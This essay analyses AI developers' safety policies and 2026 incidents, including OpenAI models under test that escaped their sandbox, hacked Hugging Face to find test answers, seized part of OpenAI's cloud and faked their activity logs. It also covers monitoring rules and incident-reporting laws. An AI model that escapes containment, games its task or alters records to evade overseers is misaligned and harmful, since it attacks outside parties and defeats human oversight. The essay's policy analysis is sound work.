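AI companies have no single measure like a capital ratio, and they write their own rules. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy was an if-then commitment: if a model was capable of catastrophic harm and the company lacked safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, the company would pause rather than train or release it.

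The policy grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail and left the higher levels for later.

Small problems appeared in the first year. In the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The 2023 policy had also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of training, but the tests in one area of risk were not designed to establish it. Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

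The first important case came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. The safeguards included stronger protection for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content.

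Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been sensible, because few companies can stop a skilled employee who already has access, but it changed the standard just before the standard took effect.

### A threshold nobody could place

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, it assessed how the policy had worked so far. It counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success because the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers and the costs had been reasonable. It also thought the policy had encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones and had influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

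The thresholds had done much less to produce agreement about danger. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead it was in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

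Developers could spend months unable to confirm or rule out that their models have reached a dangerous level of capability. Suppose that level is 100 on some scale, and a test measures a model's level with a standard error of 4 points. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence can rule out the danger only if the model scores below 93.4 (100 − 1.645 × 4), and can confirm it only if the model scores above 106.6. If each month's best model scores one point higher than the last, the developers will spend about 13 months between those two scores. A trial that halved the error would shorten this to under seven months, but if the trial took nine months, the newest model would be nine points ahead of the one in the trial.

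The same thing happened with a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's policy required a detailed argument about the dangers of misaligned goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that would fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

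Anthropic's two other reasons for the rewrite were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that the higher safety levels looked impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

### What version 3 requires

Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. The strictest measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations, but it does not promise to follow them if other companies don't.

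Its remaining promises are more modest. Williams and Freund list them:

- Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.
- Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its public models and from any internal ones that pose significant extra risk.
- It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding, and report on its progress.
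- It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly more effective and cost about the same.

If Anthropic justifies releasing a model partly by comparing the model's risk with the risk from other companies' models, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Outside experts must review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot of text from the public version.

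Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective from 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely.

### Was it ever a commitment?

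Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, led the work on version 3.0 and is its main public defender. He is also married to Anthropic's president, so he has an interest in how people judge the company. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to make companies develop safeguards faster and to test practices that laws could later require. In his experience, targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He gives the ASL-3 classifiers as an example, because they needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts Anthropic would have made them so robust without the policy. Defending the weights against states within about two years was too ambitious, because the company could have done it only by stopping or nearly stopping its other work.

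He also thinks the old rules gave staff a bad incentive. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold required an extremely costly response, people would look for reasons to say it had not.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replies that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects that a promise is worth little if its author can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

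The text partly supports each side. Even the first version had an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The wider exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the common impression that the promise was binding.

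Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would have let competitors get ahead. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best choice. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. They add that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

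They are probably right that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that nobody expects the company to keep. But Habryka is right about what kind of promise it was. Anthropic accepted burdens because of its policy in May 2025, then changed the policy in February 2026 when the expected burdens became much larger. A regulator could reasonably rely on a voluntary threshold to speed up safeguards that aren't too burdensome, but should not expect one to stop a company for long.

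### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI reached its highest cybersecurity threshold in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for dangerous capabilities, *High* and the more severe *Critical*. A model that is *High* in cybersecurity can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI may release it with adequate safeguards. A model is *Critical* if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

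In its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had no such standard at the time, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. Less than 16 months later, OpenAI had a model that might have crossed that threshold.

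OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. The next day, it announced stricter security controls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and many other Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments. Every use of Astra with software tools now required automated monitoring. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it checked. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they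 were supposed to stop the activity. The company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. It is therefore hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*,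 2026).

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. OpenAI can argue that the August controls were the Critical standard that the framework required, and that it stopped whatever fell short of them. But the promise was to halt development until a standard existed, and some development went on while OpenAI was still working out its controls. OpenAI formally decided that Astra was Critical at the same time as it decided that Astra was safe to release, so the Critical decision did not lead to any further halt. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

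Outsiders also had no agreed level of safety to compare the safeguards with. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Classifiers and account monitoring would then have to catch the attempts that got through. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leaders decide what is sufficient after hearing from an internal advisory group.

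### The UK institute's test

More independent evidence about Astra's abilities came after its release. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI rated both models Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded.

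*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute's staff designed Zero Energy to resemble a company network whose security had been properly planned and reviewed. The institute had not planted a way in. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute saw the models do original security research on their own, which it had not seen before.

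Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The 12 successes are strong evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were below about 78 per cent and the runs were independent, the chance of a perfect score would be less than 5 per cent (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

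The test conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security staff were trying to stop them, and a setup mistake gave them a head start. The test therefore shows what the models can do in a simulation, but not how often someone using the public version could break into a real company. The institute thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

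Results from Irregular, an outside testing company, are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test that uses real software and hardware, the model solved none of the "elite" challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 17 per cent of the hard ones for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be, so a cautious reader could have put Astra just above or just below the threshold.

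The institute's tests are also going out of date quickly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built a series of harder simulations, and by December two models could reliably complete the hardest. A regulator that tied a trigger to a particular test would need to have the next test ready before models could reliably pass the current one.

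### Measures, discretion and rivals

Tests of AI models can give earlier warning than bank capital figures, but the results are much less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI both handled this uncertainty by acting once they could no longer rule out a capability. This is a good rule for safeguards that a company can afford, but it will become less informative as models improve, because soon nobody will be able to rule out the capability in any new frontier model. Companies will then need a second threshold, based on stronger evidence, to decide when more drastic action is necessary.

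Congress fixed the penalties for banks in law, and regulators decided which category each bank was in. A bank whose capital fell to 7 per cent could not redefine "undercapitalised" as less than 6 per cent. At the AI companies, the same organisation writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can revise the wording. An outside regulator still has discretion, as IndyMac's did, but it can refuse what a company wants, and an inspector general can investigate its decisions.

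The bank rules also applied to every insured bank, so no bank could use a reckless competitor as an excuse. Both AI companies have kept some room to relax their safeguards because of what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, though OpenAI must announce the change, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remain more protective than the other company. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company will slow down very much on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's experience is slight evidence against his view, since the company accepted weeks of delay and considerable expense while its rivals carried on. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident, and no company is yet known to have held back a leading model for many months because of a threshold alone.

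Making the policies legally binding would solve only part of the problem. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which might stop a company from quietly ignoring its threshold. But the company could still change the threshold, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

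## Did years of warning speed up the response to the AI incidents of 2026?

If describing failures in advance helps, officials should respond faster to failures they were warned about. In 2026, AI models escaped from the environments where companies were testing them and attacked other organisations. Safety researchers had said for years that this might happen, so the incidents offer a test of whether warnings speed up the response.

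| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), takes effect. |
| April | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model is so good at finding software flaws. |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government testing of new models. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. |
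| 30 June | The department lifts the ban. |
| 6 July | The governor of Illinois signs a frontier AI law. |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI models under test escape and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the attackers were its own models. |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government to back work on tools for pacing automated AI development. |
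| August | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's issues a subpoena. |
| November | Voters elect a Congress that is keener on AI regulation. |
| 1 December | Britain's AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models beat its hardest simulated network. |

By early December, Congress had still not passed a binding law on frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill that Congress did pass.

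### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and put the models in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the models began to break out around 9 July. Once they reached the internet, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked the company to get them. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack anyone.

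Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack. It could tell that an AI system was responsible, and it suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. But it could not identify the model, even after reconstructing more than 17,000 events, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, about a week after the attack began.

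Hugging Face also had trouble using American AI models to analyse the attack, because their safeguards kept blocking requests that looked like attempts to prepare one. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Developers had built the American models' safeguards for a failure they had foreseen, in which criminals use a model to hack, but in July the safeguards hindered the victim of a different failure.

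### How closely had anyone described it?

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes this and describes a close precedent. In April a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did so, and then also got onto the wider internet. Reward hacking, which led OpenAI's models to seek the answers, had been a standard worry since 2016. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models could cheat by hacking through the infrastructure they use.

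California recognized this danger in law about ten months before the attack, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The law's "catastrophic risks" include a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and one that evades its developer's control, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The law is therefore better evidence of foresight than an old remark that someone found after the attack.

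These descriptions explained the mechanism well but gave less detail about the circumstances. Most rules and proposals dealt with models that a company was about to release, but here the damage came from a test inside the company. SB 53 also defined the danger in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial loss was small.

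Many people had not believed the warnings. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed the idea of models acting against their users' wishes as "science fiction". Some of the loudest warnings came from AI companies, and sceptics thought the companies were advertising how powerful their products were.

### Where did the time go?

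OpenAI detected the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the test system, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. The attack began two weeks after the alert.

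OpenAI's staff already had the authority to act, since a company can stop its own test at any time. The delay was therefore mostly in recognising what the signs meant and deciding to act on them. Their position was much like that of the officials who heard in August 2001 about the arrest of a flight student who had behaved strangely. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

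A rule for when to stop testing might have helped here more than a better description. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to stop any test in which a model reached the internet without permission, the test would have stopped in late May, about six weeks before the attack. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly proposed stopping a system that used a loophole left open on purpose. Such a rule would cause some false alarms, because hacking tests are meant to provoke strange behaviour, but having to restart a test is a minor problem compared with breaking into another company.

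The delay also harmed OpenAI. On 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's agents exploited another flaw and then gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

The public record does not suggest that any regulator knew about the May and June signs at the time. After 21 July, officials knew what had happened but had few powers designed to deal with it. No federal rule required companies to report on their internal models. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's announcement. In a letter reported by CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for details that no AI law had required it to provide.

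One existing power was criminal prosecution. The June order had directed the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). But the order targeted people who attack on purpose. Courts would have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility to apply the main computer crime law to an attack that no human intended.

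### What Washington did quickly

The federal government had moved much faster over Mythos, whose reported ability to find thousands of flaws in major operating systems alarmed national security officials in April. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the White House briefly considered requiring some form of review before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew one version of an executive order because he feared it would make American companies less competitive. The version he signed on 2 June, about two months after Mythos appeared, invited companies to give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release and explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence.

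Ten days later, the Commerce Department did something that came close to one. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the more guarded public counterpart of Mythos, the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department could act within days because it used an existing power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed letter", which officials use to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence, and calls its use on AI models unprecedented. The FDA had improvised in a similar way when it seized Elixir Sulfanilamide over its misleading name. An export rule was poorly suited to a weakness in a model's safeguards, because an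 American could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreigner.

Nobody seems to have agreed in advance on when such a ban should end. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. The government lifted the ban after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help create a common scale for rating how serious such workarounds are. That scale would have been more useful in May. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety.

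The shock of Mythos explains the timing of the response better than the older warnings do. The administration had already heard those warnings when it revoked a 2023 order that required companies to share safety test results with the government. In June 2026 it asked companies to share some of that information voluntarily.

Earlier preparation did shape what officials could do once they wanted to act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body founded in 2023 under another name, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. After Mythos it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By late July there was also a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which existing state laws already covered. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill would override those laws, and that the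 override could survive even if a court struck down the new federal duties. As with the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, a shock prompted politicians to act, and much of the text came from earlier work.

Officials were also focused on the model's release, while the incident happened during testing. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company made the model widely available on 9 July after talks about safeguards. At about the same time, copies of the model were breaking out of OpenAI's test environment.

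### What could regulators have learned by law?

Three American states and the European Union have laws that require developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that the state laws closely resemble one another.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
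| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What companies must report | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or deception by a model that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights law |
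| Models used only inside the company | Covered if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Uncertain |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only California's law was in force in July.

OpenAI probably did not have to report anything to California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the state laws define. Three require actual physical harm or damage on a huge scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

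KQED says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are more careful, and seem to be right. The test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exclusion may not apply. The phrase about catastrophic risk is the larger obstacle. A developer would have to investigate an incident to know whether it met this condition, but reporting is meant to start such investigations.

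A report would have contained little anyway. A company must tell California when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the model was in use internally, and give a "short and plain" account of events. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. This gap is serious when the AI agents under investigation can alter the evidence. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

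The states have one other source of information about internal models. Every three months, large developers must send them summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models. But each company chooses which assessments to make, so it can reduce what the states learn by assessing less.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, casts doubt on whether the Act clearly required this. According to the paper, the definition of a serious incident dates from before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. The only relevant part is "serious harm to property", which usually means physical objects. European Commission guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they do not bind companies or courts.

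The Act's treatment of internal models is even less certain, because the Act applies mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market. An unreleased model carried out most of the July attack. LawAI argues that the Act still covered the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, also took part. An attack by unreleased models alone might fall outside the Act.

OpenAI did not report another incident, in May, in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health website. If OpenAI knew about these incidents at the time, promptly reporting either one could have given European regulators several weeks' notice that its agents were attacking outsiders.

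*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, still calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues also defend SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but they want to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The July attack supports both the approach and the criticism of how legislators carried it out. California needed to know about a model escaping its developer's control, and its law named that danger, but the law required a report only after somebody was hurt.

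State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to tighten SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports the company's preferred wording, which would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack very well but would miss a model that escaped and did something else. Newsom has since ordered officials to recommend a new definition.

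### The case for adverse event reporting

*Adverse event reporting* means collecting reports of harm and near misses in one place and looking for patterns in them. Drug regulators and aviation authorities have done this for decades. Bommasani and colleagues' report has a chapter on it.

The main argument for reporting incidents to a single office is that each company sees only its own. Suppose that escapes from test environments normally happen once a year across an industry of four equal companies. The chance that a particular company has at least one in four months is about 8 per cent (1 − e^(−1/12)), so a company that has one may put it down to bad luck. The chance that all four companies have at least one in the same four months is only about 0.004 per cent, provided the incidents are independent. If that happened, an office that received all the reports would have good reason to think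 that the models had changed.

The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that some of these incidents had previously gone undiscovered or undisclosed. They would extend reporting well beyond the largest companies. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto had shown that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A law limited to the biggest developers would not reach most people who run such models.

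Having to report problems can discourage companies from looking for them, because careful monitoring gives a company more to report. Aviation deals with this partly by protecting people who report. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. LawAI suggests a similar protection for AI companies in Europe. For California, it recommends listing observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and requiring companies to maintain reasonable methods of detecting them. A company could then decide whether to report without first judging how close the world had come to a catastrophe.

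Reporting need not be burdensome. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company in an emergency could send a short notice and provide the details later. But collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will understand them. The American nuclear regulator had a large collection of reports before the Three Mile Island accident, and OpenAI's own staff had the relevant facts in May and June.

### Was it an ordinary security lapse?

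Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he strongly suspected a "control failure" in OpenAI's testing lab. On this view, a company told powerful hacking software to hack, turned off the safeguards, left a way out and ignored the alarm. The remedy would be better security at OpenAI, and little could be learned from the incident about AI in general.

Much of what came out later supports him. OpenAI's technical report describes training that sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, as well as missed signals. It also reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ordinary ChatGPT's software and instructions. An automatic review system that OpenAI tried on records of the incident would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

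But poor security explains how the models got out better than it explains why they tried. Ordinary test software does not look for the answers on another company's servers or fake its own logs. The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also make it less likely that one careless laboratory was the whole problem. Both explanations can be true, since many of the warnings about loss of control were that companies would fail to contain misbehaving models. Regulators can require better containment whichever explanation they prefer.

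Nobody can know how governments would have responded in 2026 if there had been no warnings. Suppose officials respond quickly to 60 per cent of failures if warnings help and to 40 per cent if they don't. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that warnings help, and then saw one quick response, should become only 60 per cent confident. The actual evidence is weaker than that, because the responses to Mythos and Hugging Face were quick in some ways and slow in others.

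Comparing Europe with California does not help much either. OpenAI told European regulators more than California's law required it to tell California, but this is only weak evidence that a broader reporting duty works. OpenAI also told the public what had happened, so it might have informed the Europeans without any duty.

Even a single case can show that a correct description of a danger is not enough to produce a prompt response. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and a California law that named the danger did not require the company to report it.

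## When should regulators act before the evidence is in?

A regulator needs much less evidence to ask for a report than to ban a product. California's law required OpenAI to report an escaped model only if it had done serious harm or had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which was a high standard of evidence for a very mild duty. Many critics of AI regulation complain instead that governments are too ready to act on harms nobody has seen. That can be true of bans even if California required too much evidence for a report.

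### Acting on observed harm

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by the pseudonymous engineer prof serious, makes a good case for waiting. If officials turn a plausible worry into a rule before anyone understands the harm, they may prevent the experiments that would have shown whether the worry was justified. They then keep the rule because they are still uncertain. Engineers also design their systems around the rule, and those designs may be harder to change than the rule. The paper instead proposes an observatory with technical staff, access to companies' data and a direct route to officials who can act quickly.

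In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) puts more weight on trial and error. He would treat a new technology as innocent until proven guilty, because engineers learn a great deal from failures and cannot learn from products they are not allowed to build. The benefits of a product that never existed are also easy to overlook. If something goes wrong, courts can award damages and agencies can order recalls. Rules written beforehand tend to stay as they are. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated.

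In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) argues for regulating what AI systems do, much as governments regulate what people do. Testers cannot anticipate every task, tool and setting, so he wants independent assessment to continue after release, with earlier tests only as a baseline. Stoica has co-founded several technology companies that AI rules might affect. His comparison with people is also weaker than his title suggests. As he acknowledges, doctors and drivers have to qualify before they start. A dangerous AI system, unlike a dangerous person, can also be copied onto many computers.

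These writers would sometimes let regulators act before people get hurt. The observatory proposal would let officials act on evidence from tests and near misses. Thierer accepts the strictest controls for harms that are "irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He also lists "highly probable" as a condition, and it is unclear how many conditions a danger has to meet. An AI-assisted epidemic would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that it is highly probable.

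An observatory might have learned about OpenAI's escaping agents in May, six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had reported them. A government that wants to act on observed harm therefore still has to make some rules, such as a reporting requirement, before the harm occurs.

### Making companies produce the evidence

A second group wants "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the phrase covers a broad coalition. Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued for a more careful version in 2024, in which governments adopt "highly committal" policies only after the evidence of risk meets a high standard. In the meantime, governments can encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, track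 harm afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

This division seems sensible because it requires the most evidence where a mistake would do the most harm. Deciding what should count as evidence is harder. Health officials usually look for randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also rely on theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a randomised trial of an AI-assisted epidemic, so a regulator who insisted on the medical standard would never act on that risk.

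Casper and colleagues worry that people will use the demand for evidence to postpone rules that would produce it. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule, because the process rule will generate evidence.

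Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws covering some of the others.

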